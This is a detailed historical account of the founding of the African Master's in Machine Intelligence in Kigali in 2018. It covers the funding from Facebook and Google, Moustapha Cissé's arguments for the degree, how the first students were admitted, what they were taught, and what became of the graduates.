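# The founding of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence at AIMS Rwanda in 2018

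## AIMS, Moustapha Cissé and the case for an African machine learning degree

The African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) is a one-year degree in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its founders used "machine intelligence" to mean machine learning and its applications. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), a network of postgraduate centres, opened the programme in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2018 with money from Facebook and Google. Moustapha Cissé, a Senegalese computer scientist who was then setting up a Google laboratory in Ghana, founded and directed it. The first cohort of about 30 students paid no tuition and received accommodation, food and a stipend.

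Nearly all public information about the founding comes from people and organizations with a stake in it: the institute, the sponsors, Cissé, and lecturers who taught there. They disagree on some dates and numbers, so it matters who gave a figure and when.

### The institute

Neil Turok, a South African physicist, founded AIMS in Cape Town in 2003. In UCLouvain's interview *We want the next Einstein to be African*, he traced the idea to teaching at a primary school in Lesotho when he was 18, where the pupils were bright but had no opportunities. Years later, when he was a professor at Cambridge, his parents challenged him to do something for South Africa, and all he could think of was a centre for teaching mathematics. CERN Courier's *Empowering Africa's youth to shape its future* (2018) places that challenge at a family dinner in 2001. The first centre occupied a derelict resort hotel in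 Muizenberg, near Cape Town. According to AIMS South Africa, centres followed in Senegal in 2011, Ghana in 2012, Cameroon in 2013, Tanzania in 2014 and Rwanda in 2016. By September 2018 the network had almost 2,000 graduates.

The standard AIMS degree, a master's in mathematical sciences, runs from August to June. Students spend ten weeks on problem solving and computing. For the next 18 weeks they take two courses at a time in three-week blocks, then spend ten weeks writing a thesis under a supervisor. Visiting lecturers, mostly from abroad, teach the block courses. They propose their own topics and live on campus with the students, who may come to them in the evening for extra tutorials. AIMS pays for fees, relocation, housing and food, and gives each student a computer. Between five and ten resident tutors help when a visiting lecturer goes too fast. CERN Courier's account is favourable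 and ends by inviting physicists to teach there, but other lecturers described similar arrangements.

AIMS could start a machine learning degree largely because of its block system. Visiting lecturers came for three weeks at a time, so the institute could teach the subject with almost no machine learning staff of its own.

Published figures differ on how hard it was to get into AIMS. When it announced the new degree, Facebook (2018) reported around 6,000 applications for the network's 250 places a year, or 24 for each place. Two months later, CERN Courier reported more than 2,000 students competing for about 50 places at each centre, which would make some 12,000 applications across six centres, double Facebook's figure. Perhaps many students applied to several centres and CERN Courier counted them each time, but neither publisher explained its count. The Rwandan centre drew far fewer applications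 at first. AIMS Rwanda (2016) reported 295 for its first class of 44, fewer than seven for each place.

### Kigali and Quantum Leap Africa

That first class of 17 women and 27 men from ten countries arrived on 27 August 2016. (TWAS, the World Academy of Sciences, reported 45 students, 16 of them women.) President Paul Kagame gave the keynote address at the official launch on 3 April 2017 and, according to his website (2017), told AIMS it could count on Rwanda as "a committed partner".

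AIMS had signed a partnership agreement with Rwanda's education ministry, and it moved its global headquarters to the country. Thierry Zomahoun, the chief executive of AIMS, told the launch audience that the partnership would help reverse the brain drain of African thinkers and innovators, IT-Online reported.

The plan also included a research centre in Kigali, Quantum Leap Africa, which would host AMMI. AIMS presented it in 2017 as Africa's first research centre in quantum science, but the road map meeting that March brought together more than 30 data scientists. AIMS Rwanda's *Quantum Leap Africa (QLA)* describes research in data science and "smart systems engineering", with quantum information to come at a later stage, and a mandate to train innovators in information science. A machine learning degree fitted that mandate well. When Marc Deisenroth, a machine learning lecturer at Imperial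 College London, wanted to spend part of his 2018 sabbatical at AIMS, he wrote to Quantum Leap Africa's director, Prince Osei. Deisenroth recalled in *Sabbatical Reflections* that the two agreed on a syllabus outline at once. *Vector hosts internship program for African machine learning students*, from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute that later took in some of the graduates, also places the first cohort at Quantum Leap Africa.

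Turok linked the two projects in 2018, when he called AMMI a first step towards preparing Africa for a coming quantum revolution in information technology. The other founders did not give the degree that purpose in their statements, and Cissé argued for the degree on other grounds.

### Cissé before AMMI

Cissé grew up in Senegal. In IFC's *Interview with Moustapha Cissé* (2024), he recalled that at 19 he nearly died of an illness his doctors had misdiagnosed, and then went to university to study mathematics, physics and artificial intelligence. He told the story to explain the health company he runs now, so it is weak evidence of what motivated the master's degree.

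Cissé defended his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Extreme Classification*, in Paris on 25 July 2014. It deals with programs that must sort images or documents into thousands of possible categories. The usual method trains a separate classifier for every category, which becomes slow when there are very many. Cissé instead gave each category, or set of categories, a short code of ones and zeros, so that the program had to predict only the digits of the code. A second step then recovered the categories from those digits. Part of this work appeared in 2013 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), the leading meeting in the field.

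From Paris he went to Facebook's AI research group. He was still there in the autumn of 2017, when Microsoft listed him among the five organisers of the first Black in AI workshop, an event at that year's NIPS for Black researchers to present their work and discuss how to increase their numbers. Accounts differ on whether he also founded Black in AI. VentureBeat called him its founder in June 2018, but the organisation names two co-founders, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe, and does not mention him in its account of its origins.

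By then Cissé had moved to Google, which announced a research centre in Accra, Ghana, on 13 June 2018. He signed the announcement, *Google AI in Ghana* (Dean and Cisse, 2018), as the centre's head, alongside Jeff Dean, a senior figure in Google's AI division. They argued that the world should be well represented in the development of AI. Seven weeks later Cissé used much the same argument for AMMI.

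### The argument from representation

AIMS (2018) announced the degree in a press release on 31 July, which included a statement by Cissé. Machine intelligence was already improving medical diagnosis, industry and science, he said, and large investments had pushed it forward quickly. But he said the people advancing it were few and did not represent the world's diversity. Because background and environment strongly influence which challenges people choose to work on, the field was less able to face global problems than it could be. AMMI would train young scientists to bring the field "a fresh perspective" and to develop it across Africa for the benefit of African societies. That October he made the case in a one-page column in *Nature*, titled *Look to Africa to advance artificial intelligence* (2018).

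Cissé also argued in Quartz's *How a master's program in machine intelligence* that without African researchers, many chances to use the technology for a better and more stable world go to waste. His July statement does not mention bias, but Facebook argued that algorithms can pick up bias from how people design and train them, so a more diverse community should take part in all of the work, from defining problems to criticising results. Cissé surely agreed, since VentureBeat described his research at the time as an effort to make learning algorithms fairer and more reliable, and the workshop he had helped to organise listed "data bias prevention" among its purposes.

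The best supported part of the case is its premise that few researchers come from Africa, though the figures come from other people. Some are from the Deep Learning Indaba (Zulu for "gathering"), a week of machine learning lectures and practical sessions that a group of mostly South African researchers first held in Johannesburg in September 2017. In the organisers' report, *Strengthening African Machine Learning*, Mohamed (2017) found that no paper accepted by NIPS in 2016 or in the previous ten years had an author at an African research institution. More than 1,000 authors at the 2016 meeting had American affiliations. At the same conference, in Barcelona, Gebru counted six Black people, including herself, among 5,500 participants.

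The two tallies count different things, and neither covers all Africans in the field. Gebru's includes Black people from anywhere. Mohamed's, as he pointed out, leaves out Africans who work abroad. Cissé's 2013 paper, for example, came from a Paris laboratory. Mohamed's zero does show that African institutions were absent from the field's main conference, and a degree taught in Africa is at least aimed at that problem.

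Cissé asserted that researchers' backgrounds shape the problems they choose. This is plausible, and the Indaba offers some illustration. Its 157 research posters included projects on malaria, tuberculosis, water shortages and the translation of local languages, but also on astronomical data and large prime numbers, and nobody compared the mix with that of a conference elsewhere. Employers and funders also influence what researchers study. A graduate from Dakar who takes a job in California may well work on the same problems as colleagues there. Cissé's wording is consistent with this, since he named environment as well as background. Environment, rather than background, is the reason to teach people in Africa instead of simply paying for them to study overseas.

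The argument that narrow teams fail to notice bias has a similar gap. Mohamed cited software for predicting reoffending that was biased against Black people, and image systems that learned sexist associations, and called a more diverse group of scientists the first step to avoiding such flaws. These examples show that biased systems get built, but showing that a different team would have caught the bias would require a comparison between teams, which none of the founding texts includes.

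There is better evidence of wasted talent. The first Indaba drew almost 750 applications and had room for fewer than half of them. The organisers could pay travel and lodging for only 70 students, most of them South African, because flights from further away cost too much. One participant wrote that lecturers who knew the subject "just don't exist" in their department. VentureBeat put the share of Africans under 25 at 60 per cent, which suggests how many people might one day want such training but not how many were ready for it in 2018. Applications also measure interest more than ability, and the Indaba's applicants had rated their own skills.

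It was unclear whether a master's degree would fix this. Mohamed offered one encouraging comparison, with India, whose institutions also had no papers at NIPS in 2006 but averaged about 20 authors a year a decade later. He did not trace the change to any one kind of training, however. His data on applicants suggest that students moved steadily from undergraduate to master's study, but that most then left for industry and few went on to doctorates or postdoctoral work. Visiting lecturers can teach courses, but they cannot easily stay for the three or four years that a doctoral student needs. Facebook hoped that "a significant fraction" of the graduates would go on to a PhD or to research laboratories "in Africa and beyond", but sending graduates abroad fits poorly with Zomahoun's hope of reversing the brain drain.

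AIMS and its partners made larger claims for the degree in the July announcement. They said they believed a well-connected community of African practitioners would narrow the technology gap, strengthen economies and enable better governance. They gave no evidence that it would improve governance and did not explain how it would do so.

### Why Rwanda

AIMS had centres in Ghana, where Cissé's new laboratory was, and in Senegal, where he came from, but he chose Kigali. He explained why in an October 2018 article by Karuhanga for the Rwandan newspaper *The New Times*, which AMMI reposted as *Why Africa pioneer master's programme in machine intelligence came to Rwanda*. He said the degree fitted Rwanda's goal of becoming a hub for innovation, which would require attracting top talent, research institutions and industrial laboratories. He may have been speaking diplomatically to the host country's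 newspaper. Practical reasons probably counted as well, since Kigali already had the AIMS headquarters, a government partnership and a research centre with a mandate in data science.

Nobody involved appears to have published an account of when Cissé took the idea to AIMS or who first approached Facebook and Google. AIMS later wrote only that the programme began as a response to the lack of African talent in AI. AIMS helped sponsor the Indaba in September 2017, while Cissé was still at Facebook. By mid-June 2018 he had recently joined Google, VentureBeat already described him as an AIMS professor, and Google planned for its Accra laboratory to work with the institute. He had therefore worked for both sponsors within the year before the announcement. It is a fair guess, though only a guess, that the money came through him.

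## What Facebook and Google contributed

When AIMS announced the degree, it named Facebook and Google as the two sponsors but did not say how much either would pay. Facebook published a figure of $4 million for its share, but Google appears never to have published one.

### The July announcement

The AIMS web page for the announcement has two dates, 11 July 2018 at the top and 31 July in the text. The second is almost certainly right. The website Innovation Village ran the AIMS release on 31 July, and ITWeb's *Facebook, Google plug into new African Master's in Machine Intelligence* (2018) followed on 1 August. Facebook's own post, Meta Research's *African Master's in Machine Intelligence* (2018), has the date 30 July. (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

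In the release, Cissé argued that the field needed researchers who better represented the world. Turok hoped to build a network of such centres by repeating the degree in other African countries, and he expected graduates to work in industry, government and science on the continent. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president for AI, said his company wanted to do social and economic good across Africa and support the technology businesses and talent already there. Jeff Dean of Google said big companies must keep working with academic institutions to train the next generation of students. He cited AMMI and the laboratory Google was about to open in Accra as examples of the company's long-term commitment to Africa.

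Most of this was goodwill. The firm promises were that teaching would start in Kigali in September and that leading experts from African and foreign institutions would give every course. Neither Pesenti nor Dean mentioned a sum, a number of scholarships or an end date for support.

Facebook also used Pesenti's statement in its own post, but left out the opening sentence, in which he said he was proud to be partnering with AIMS and Google. The post does not mention Google, so anyone who read only that post would have thought Facebook was the only sponsor.

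### Facebook's $4 million

Facebook described its support as a "multi-year commitment" of $4 million in funding, plus researchers from its laboratories in New York, California, Montreal and Paris to help train the students. It did not specify the number of years. It expected its investment to help AIMS give an opportunity to "hundreds of African students in the coming years", which is too imprecise to show how many students the money would support.

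Facebook's $4 million can't be converted into a definite amount per student because there is no right number of students to divide it by. If the money was for three classes of 30, Facebook was paying about $44,000 a student. If "hundreds" meant 300 students, the figure drops to about $13,000. Neither figure includes Google's money or the lecturers' time that Facebook also offered.

Counts of the programme's graduates conflict. AIMS's *The Timely Launch of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI)* (2021) put the number at close to 200 by August 2021, but the institute's UK charity later counted only 144 up to June 2025. Facebook does not appear to have published how much of the $4 million it eventually paid, or which classes it paid for.

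A small part of the money may appear in the accounts of that charity, which raises funds in Britain and passes them on to the rest of the AIMS network. According to AIMS-NEI (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2021), the charity received $180,000 from Facebook in the year to June 2020 and spent $179,071 of it on expenses for other parts of the network. The trustees listed this as restricted money, meaning that the donor had set conditions on its use, but did not state the purpose. AMMI is the most likely purpose, but $180,000 is less than a twentieth of what Facebook had promised. The rest could have gone straight to the AIMS secretariat in Kigali, which coordinated the network's finances and had its own donors.

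### Google's unpublished share

Google certainly helped fund the program. Quartz reported in August 2018 that Facebook and Google would fully sponsor the students. In 2019 Cissé, speaking for Google in Techpoint Africa's *How Google is driving artificial intelligence for Africa by Africans*, listed sponsoring master's degrees among the company's plans and said this was "already on" at AIMS. Yossi Matias, a Google vice-president, wrote in 2022 that Google was one of AMMI's founding partners and would continue to fund it. None of these three sources gave an amount.

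The UK charity's accounts contain one possible trace of Google's money. In the year to June 2021, the trustees released $10,568 of unspent money that they labelled "Google/Facebook". Of this, $905 was left over from Facebook's $180,000. The other $9,663 had been in the accounts since at least July 2019, in a fund called simply "UK Foundation". It may have come from Google, but the unspent amount doesn't show how large the original grant was.

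AIMS always presented the companies as equal partners. Without Google's figure there is no way to tell whether they paid equal amounts.

Google's most visible contribution was arguably Cissé, who directed AMMI while he ran the company's Accra laboratory. Google did not say in its announcements whether it counted AMMI as part of his job.

### What the companies wanted

Facebook was fairly open about its own interest, describing its support in recruiting terms as part of a commitment to "a more diverse talent pipeline". When Pesenti met the first students in October, he spoke more broadly, saying that developing African talent would be immensely valuable to the whole AI community (Pan African Visions, *AIMS launches novel masters in machine intelligence, a first in Africa*, 2018).

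Google had a more specific reason to be interested, because its new laboratory in Accra, Ghana, needed staff and few places in Africa trained people in machine learning research and engineering. When Dean and Cisse announced the laboratory in June 2018, they said it would bring together top machine learning researchers and engineers, work with local universities and take on problems in healthcare, agriculture and education. They also invited applications for jobs as research scientists and research software engineers. Dean mentioned the laboratory and the degree together in July, though he did not say that the degree would supply the laboratory's staff.

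The program supplied some staff to Google's laboratory in Accra. Abigail Annkah, a graduate of the first cohort, joined it as a research software engineer, one of the two jobs advertised in June. Brand Spur credited her work with helping to add millions of missing buildings to Google Maps. Matias noted that AMMI graduates had taken posts in Accra. But one class of about 30 was too small to staff a large laboratory, and Facebook and Google would have benefited mostly indirectly, through reputation and a larger pool of people to hire from later.

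I would be too easy to treat recruitment as a sign of bad faith.

A job in Accra was one of the few ways for a graduate to do industrial research without leaving Africa. Facebook's interest fits less well with the aim of letting graduates stay, because the laboratories it named were all in North America and Europe.

### The question of influence

The companies' links to the degree went beyond funding. Cissé had worked for both of them, and company researchers would do some of the teaching. In its July release, AIMS introduced him as AMMI's founder and director and as a professor at the institute. It left out his job at Google, although Dean mentioned the Accra laboratory further down. Quartz reported both roles in August, however, and AIMS gave both titles in its October release. He kept the Google post until 2022, according to Tech In Africa's *Moustapha Cissé Pioneering AI for African Progress*.

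The closest thing to a reply at the time was a sentence in the *New Times* article that AMMI reposted, which said the short teaching blocks would give students expertise "without undue influence on their research choices". The *New Times* did not attribute this claim to anyone or say whose influence it meant. The phrase may have referred to professors in general rather than to Facebook and Google.

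Rotating lecturers addresses worries about professors' influence well. A master's student at an ordinary university may depend on one or two local academics for ideas, supervision and references, while a lecturer who leaves after three weeks has much less power over students. Rotation addresses worries about sponsors less well. If one company sends several lecturers, rotating them does not reduce the company's presence, and the director does not rotate. Companies can also influence students without interfering in any course, by being the most attractive employers the students meet.

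The companies' influence had some limits. Facebook and Google were competitors, so neither had exclusive access to the students, and the lecturers also included academics and people from other companies. Neither AIMS nor the sponsors said in their 2018 announcements whether the companies had a say in admissions, the syllabus or the choice of director. The sponsorship agreements would probably show this, but they do not appear to be public. Neither the announcements nor the press reports contain evidence that either company steered a student's research. The arrangement still created a conflict of interest, which a short teaching block was not enough to remove.

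Some of the criticism from that autumn concerned the Accra laboratory rather than AMMI. In *Making AI Work for Africa*, Kotin (2018) warned that Google might merely create an African outpost for research it was already doing. Kotin, a Ghanaian entrepreneur with his own data analytics company, wanted Google to hire in the region, work with local firms and pay for far more training. He mentioned AMMI once, as an example of the "baby steps" Google was taking, so his complaint about the degree was that Google was doing too little, which is nearly the opposite of the worry about influence.

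Another concern is that graduates might leave Africa, but there is little evidence on this. By January 2020 Fadel Thior, a Senegalese graduate of the first cohort, was one of five interns at the Vector Institute in Canada. The internship does not show that he emigrated, and the institute described him as part of a growing community of experts in Africa. AIMS-NEI (UK) reported in 2021 that 76 per cent of graduates with jobs across the AIMS network were in Africa, as were 56 per cent of those who had gone on to further study. Those figures cover every AIMS degree, and many of the graduates were teachers or university lecturers. Machine learning graduates had more offers from abroad, so the share of them in Africa may well be lower.

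### How long the sponsorship lasted

The sponsorship continued after the degree left Rwanda. AIMS ran AMMI in Rwanda and Ghana, then moved it to Senegal, where a class of 39 started in January 2021, according to AIMS Senegal's *African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI)*. The following year, Google promised further funding. Kiilu, a student in the 2022 class, still described the programme as sponsored by Google and Meta.

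After that the record is patchy. Mabiala's *African Masters in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) Scholarship* (2024) described a full scholarship covering tuition, accommodation and living expenses, so the programme still had funding. His class had only 15 students, fewer than half the number who had started in 2021. AIMS-NEI (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2026) listed no AMMI graduates for the academic year 2024–2025. The report still included AMMI among the institute's degrees and gave no reason for the lack of graduates. AIMS may have paused admissions, or perhaps no class finished within that year.

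Google also funded AIMS through other programmes. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, agreed to fund 40 scholarships a year for four years on a new master's in AI for Science at AIMS South Africa. fundsforNGOs advertised the call for the class starting in September 2026. The degree is separate from AMMI and applies machine learning to cosmology, epidemiology and ecology.

Google reported in *Broadening advanced AI education across Africa* that Google.org, its charitable arm, had given $4 million to the FATE Foundation, a Nigerian organization working with AIMS on AI teaching. None of this money was for AMMI, though the grant is easy to confuse with Facebook's $4 million. The programme it funded began in Nigeria in August 2026 with a plan to train more than 30,000 students. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) valued the programme at $1.1 million, perhaps because that was the Nigerian share.

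When the UK charity's trustees signed their report in April 2026, AIMS was in talks with Google and other funders about renewing existing grants and securing new ones. The trustees did not say whether the talks covered AMMI, and they did not name Meta among the funders. AMMI's home page still listed Facebook and Google as partners in June 2026. Facebook had renamed itself Meta almost five years earlier, so the page is poor evidence that either sponsor was still paying.

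## How the first students were chosen and taught

Anyone who learned of AMMI from the July announcement had ten days to apply. According to the call as Opportunities for Africans (2018) published it, applicants had to email a résumé, transcripts and a cover letter by 10 August for a September start. The call did not mention a required degree, a minimum grade or letters of reference.

Facebook's post of 30 July, which directed applicants for 2018–2019 to the AIMS website, appears to be the first call for applications. Jonas Ngnawé, a Cameroonian engineer who won a place, recalled in AIMS's *#AlumoftheWeek* (2022) that he applied after seeing Cissé and Turok's announcement. Abigail Annkah, who later joined Google's laboratory in Accra, heard about the degree from a lecturer at the University of Ghana, according to African Eye Report's *Founder of AMMI Urges Africans to Invest in Research, Machine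 Intelligence* (2018).

By then AIMS had arranged for at least one lecturer. Before the programme began, MacKay reported in *How a Masters programme in machine intelligence is closing an African tech gap* that Deisenroth was on secondment to AIMS to teach a course on the foundations of machine learning. He moved to Kigali in August. In mid-October Annkah said she had been there for a month, so AIMS had only about five weeks after the deadline to choose the students and get them to Rwanda.

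### Who got in

The only published count of applicants comes from the Vector Institute, which wrote in January 2020 that AMMI had accepted 31 students from over 1,000 applicants, or about 3 per cent. The institute had no known part in admissions and did not say where it got the number. A thousand applications in ten days is a lot for a new degree, though the first Indaba had drawn almost 750 for a single week of teaching. AIMS may also have counted people who had applied for its regular master's. The 6 per cent acceptance rate on AMMI's home page is undated and appears beside a total of 23 countries, so it must cover later classes too.

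AIMS did not explain how it chose among the applicants. The *New Times* article that AMMI reposted mentioned "rigorous selection processes" but did not describe them. According to the February 2019 press release *AIMS Launches Applications For Second Intake Of African Master's In Machine Intelligence*, applicants for the second class needed a bachelor's degree in mathematics, computer science, electrical engineering or an equivalent subject, an interest or background in AI, and a strong interest in using science to solve national or continental problems. AIMS may have applied the same criteria in 2018, or it may have written them after seeing the first applicants. AMMI's *Admissions* (2020) also listed a B average and three references.

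Several of the first students already had a master's degree. Ngnawé had an engineering degree and a master's from AIMS Cameroon, and had been taking online courses in machine learning while working as a software engineer. Emmanuel Echeonwu, a Nigerian computer science graduate, had a master's in geospatial and mapping sciences from the University of Glasgow, according to another AIMS *#AlumOfTheWeek* interview (2022). AIMS Ghana's *Ines Birimahire* describes a Rwandan student who had worked for almost three years as a materials supervisor and then written an AIMS thesis on investment and reinsurance. Annkah, by contrast, had a bachelor's degree in statistics.

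Few of the first students seem to have had much experience of machine learning. Fadel Thior was a year into a master's in computer science when he and two friends tried to build a question-answering chatbot. They could code but didn't know any of the usual software frameworks. Aisha Alaagib had studied mathematics and wanted to apply machine learning to cryptography, but had no background in it. Ahmed Eltayeb Khalid told AIMS that his introduction to the field was an undergraduate project on smarter traffic lights. Deisenroth found that the class had strong mathematical backgrounds. For some students, AMMI was therefore a way to move into machine learning from mathematics or engineering rather than a first step into postgraduate study.

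### The size of the class

The published figures for the first cohort disagree slightly, except for those in the *New Times*, which are further off.

| Who gave the figures | Students | Countries | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, October 2018, in Pan African Visions | 31 | 11 | 40% |
| Deisenroth, in *My four-month sabbatical at AIMS Rwanda* | 31 | 11 | 42% |
| *The New Times*, October 2018, reposted by AMMI | 35 | 11 | 44% |
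| AIMS, February 2019 release | 30 | 10 | 43% |

Most of these differences could be explained if the class had 13 women. Thirteen out of 31 is 41.9 per cent, which rounds to Deisenroth's 42, and 13 out of 30 is 43.3 per cent, which rounds to the figure AIMS gave in February. The 40 per cent given in October would then be a looser rounding. This is an inference, because nobody published the number of women, but it suggests that one man left during the year and that he was the only student from his country. Cissé had already given the number of students as 30 in his *Nature* column in the autumn, so either the man left early or Cissé was rounding.

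The *New Times* figures of 35 students and 44 per cent women are inconsistent, since 15 women would be 43 per cent and 16 would be 46. The newspaper may have taken the total from a list of offers, some of which applicants turned down. It also reported that two of the students were Rwandan. Annkah said three were from Ghana and that she was the only woman among them.

The newspaper called the share of women a first for AIMS, though it was only a little higher than the 39 per cent in AIMS Rwanda's first class in 2016. When African Eye Report asked Cissé what AMMI was doing to attract women, he rejected the idea that women dislike science and blamed the environment, but named no specific measure.

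### The degree and its timetable

The degree was known as the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI), but the *New Times* reported that its formal title was a master's in mathematical sciences with a specialisation in machine intelligence. Adding a specialisation to a degree that AIMS Rwanda already taught may have been quicker than getting a new one approved. That would help to explain how AIMS could announce AMMI in July and teach it in September, but AIMS did not give this as a reason.

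AIMS described the degree as lasting one year, while the *New Times* described it as a ten-month programme ending in June 2019. Both probably meant an academic year, which is about the length of the regular AIMS master's.

According to Deisenroth, the usual block lasted three weeks, with ten hours of lectures a week plus tutorials and laboratory sessions. For AMMI, the *New Times* reported that blocks were expected to last two to three weeks, while AIMS mentioned blocks of up to six weeks. Few lecturers were on campus at any one time, and Deisenroth thought this gave students more of their attention than they could have had in a class of 150.

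The obvious drawback of this system is its fast pace. Thior estimated that in three weeks his class did what other university students do in two or three months. He said of the lectures that "it can take a week to digest" what he heard in ten minutes, and a week was a third of the course. The resident tutors, who stayed all year and knew how every student was doing, were presumably the main remedy.

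An experienced machine learning researcher from the international community also mentored each student, who was in turn supposed to mentor an undergraduate or school pupil at home. AIMS Senegal's *African Master's in Machine Intelligence Application*, which invited the second intake to apply, reported that the first students were mentoring people at their former institutions. They would also mentor the next class after graduating. AIMS did not publish how often mentors and students spoke or whether every student took part.

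### What they studied

The programme started from linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices), calculus, statistics and probability, and went on to simple learning algorithms. Deisenroth listed several more advanced topics:

- Gaussian processes, which predict a quantity and also estimate how uncertain the prediction is
- approximate inference, for estimating probabilities that would take too long to calculate exactly
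- graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another
- kernel methods, which find curved patterns by measuring how similar pairs of examples are
- advanced optimization, the search for the settings that give a model the smallest error
- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards

He wrote that the degree gave equal weight to applied subjects: deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and the processing of language and images.

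His own course was fairly theoretical. AMMI's *Foundations of Machine Learning 2018/19* lists five mathematical topics followed by 11 in machine learning. A standard block would have allowed less than two hours of lectures for each of the 16, but he was in Kigali for four months, so he probably had more time. Four tutors worked with him: Kossi Amouzouvi from AIMS Rwanda, Oluwafemi Azeez from Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Kigali, and Steindór Sæmundsson and Pedro Martinez Mediano from Imperial.

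Deisenroth wanted students to see why common algorithms work and what they assume. Linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of inputs, is a good example because the syllabus covers it in four stages:

1. In maximum likelihood estimation, students look for the weights that make the observed data most probable. If the errors follow a bell curve of constant width, these are the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors. With many weights and little data, however, the model fits random noise as well as the real pattern.
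2. Maximum a posteriori estimation deals with this by assuming in advance that large weights are unlikely. If that assumption also takes the form of a bell curve, the calculation becomes the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.
3. Bayesian linear regression keeps all possible weights and gives each set a probability, instead of picking the best one. Predictions then come with a measure of uncertainty.
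4. Each set of weights defines a function from inputs to outputs, so probabilities for the weights are also probabilities for functions.

The fourth stage leads directly to Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to functions without using a fixed list of weights. The syllabus then covers Bayesian optimization, which often uses a Gaussian process to choose which settings of a machine learning system to try next when each trial takes a lot of time or computation.

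Principal component analysis, a method for summarising many measurements in a few, gets similar treatment. It can be derived by looking for the directions in which the data vary most, or for those onto which the data can be flattened with the least loss. Both give the same answer because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the variation kept and the variation lost add up to a fixed total.

The material was demanding for one course and would have suited mathematicians better than programmers. Deisenroth did not report marks, but he said the students were really engaged and that some of their discussions changed how he thought about and explained the subject.

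### Other lecturers

In early 2019 Jean-Philippe Vert, a French researcher who applies machine learning to biology, taught kernel methods with Yunlong Jiao as his teaching assistant (Jiao, 2019, *Spring 2019*). The course began with linear models and the same penalty on large weights that appears in Deisenroth's syllabus. It then used kernels to extend those models to curved patterns and to data such as strings and graphs. Students worked through the mathematics in practical sessions and wrote their own program to fit one of the models.

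Mines ParisTech's *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* describes the final project, which used the activity of 4,654 genes in tumour samples from early-stage breast cancer. Students had 184 samples labelled by whether the cancer had returned within five years, and had to predict relapse for 92 others. With about 25 times as many genes as samples, a linear model without a penalty can fit the known cases perfectly and still be useless on new ones, so the project tested the main idea of the course.

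Teams of up to three sent in their predictions by one o'clock on Friday 1 February and presented their methods that afternoon. Two quizzes made up 60 per cent of the mark, the presentation 20 per cent, and the accuracy of the predictions the other 20 per cent. Accuracy depended on how well a team ranked patients who relapsed above those who did not.

Kyunghyun Cho of New York University taught deep learning for natural language processing. His *Teaching outside NYU* lists AMMI from 2019 onwards, so his first course there was most likely for this cohort. The Vector Institute's research director, Richard Zemel, and faculty member Toniann Pitassi also taught in Kigali, as did graduate students David Madras and Elliot Creager.

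The *New Times* reported in October that 29 experts, including Cissé, had agreed to teach. No public list of them seems to exist. The call for applications promised lecturers only from international institutions, unlike the July announcement from AIMS. The visiting lecturers named above came from Britain, France, the United States and Canada, while the two people from African institutions on Deisenroth's team were tutors. This pattern may not be representative because so many names are missing, but it fits Cissé's complaint that Africa had too few specialists.

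### After the course

AIMS said in February 2019 that the first cohort would graduate in June, but gave July in its call for the second intake. There seems to be no report of the ceremony or count of how many students finished. AIMS (2019) did report a graduation in Kigali on 21 June, at which 37 students received master's degrees in mathematical sciences. These do not appear to be AMMI's first class of 30, although AMMI's formal title was very similar to the name of their degree. At least 25 of the 37 had majored in climate science, which leaves at most 12 who could have been AMMI students.

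The careers of a few graduates are on record, mostly because AIMS or an employer chose to profile them, so these graduates are probably more successful than average. At the launch, Abigail Annkah (spelled "Aankah" in African Eye Report, but "Annkah" in Google Research's *Abigail Annkah*) said she was particularly interested in academia and wanted to encourage people in Ghana to take up mathematics. In Google's *How Abigail Annkah is using AI to improve maps in Africa*, she said that AMMI was her first exposure to machine learning and that she wrote her thesis on biochemical image segmentation (dividing an image into meaningful regions). She then spent two years as a resident at Google's Accra laboratory before getting a permanent job there, and she used the same kind of technique in her mapping work at the laboratory.

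Zemel offered six students research internships at the Vector Institute. The institute named Irene Kameni, Kobby Panford-Quainoo, Thior, Birimahire and Alaagib as interns, but did not say what happened to the sixth offer. Zemel said Africans found it very difficult to get into graduate programmes and suggested regular internships as a way in.

Alaagib worked on combining different types of data, such as images and text, and co-authored a paper for NeurIPS 2019 (formerly NIPS). She planned to return to AIMS as a tutor and researcher. Thior went on to a second internship at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Both said they wanted more experience abroad before going home. Birimahire had hoped to do a doctorate on machine translation for languages with few translated texts, but AIMS Ghana's profile lists her as an automation consultant.

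Echeonwu began a doctorate at Nnamdi Azikiwe University in Nigeria and won a Google PhD fellowship in 2021. Ngnawé took up a Google residency in Accra and later moved to Canada for a doctorate at Université Laval and Mila. In 2019 he also taught fourth-year students for a week at his old engineering school in Yaoundé. He used Deisenroth's lecture notes from AMMI (Ngnawé, 2019, *Crash Course Introduction to Statistical Machine Learning*).

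## The October launch, the press coverage and what became of the claims

AIMS held a launch ceremony for the degree on Monday 15 October 2018, about a month after the first students arrived in Kigali. AIMS dated its press release 16 October but wrote that the launch was "today", as the copy in Pan African Visions shows, which would make the launch a day late. AIMS Rwanda gives the date as the 15th, and Zomahoun was already talking to reporters about the launch that Monday.

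Teaching began in September 2018 and the launch ceremony followed in October, so the institute's own pages give different months for the launch. AMMI's *About* page and AIMS Senegal give September, while AIMS Rwanda and an AIMS article from August 2021 give October. AIMS had also announced "the launch" in July. *The New Times* reported in the week of the ceremony that the course would begin that month, but Abigail Annkah's remarks to African Eye Report at the launch show that classes were already under way.

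### What the founders said in Kigali

AIMS does not seem to have published a guest list for the launch. Zomahoun and Cissé spoke to reporters there, and Facebook's Jerome Pesenti said he had enjoyed meeting the students, presumably at the same event. Cissé's was the only statement from Google in the October release.

Zomahoun told reporters that AIMS had "made history". He said that artificial intelligence was a huge wave that would change every part of life and every kind of business, and that Africa, as the youngest continent, had the talent to lead. He was calmer in the press release and returned to Turok's reasons for founding AIMS, that ability does not depend on geography or race and that Africans should be able to do advanced research in Africa.

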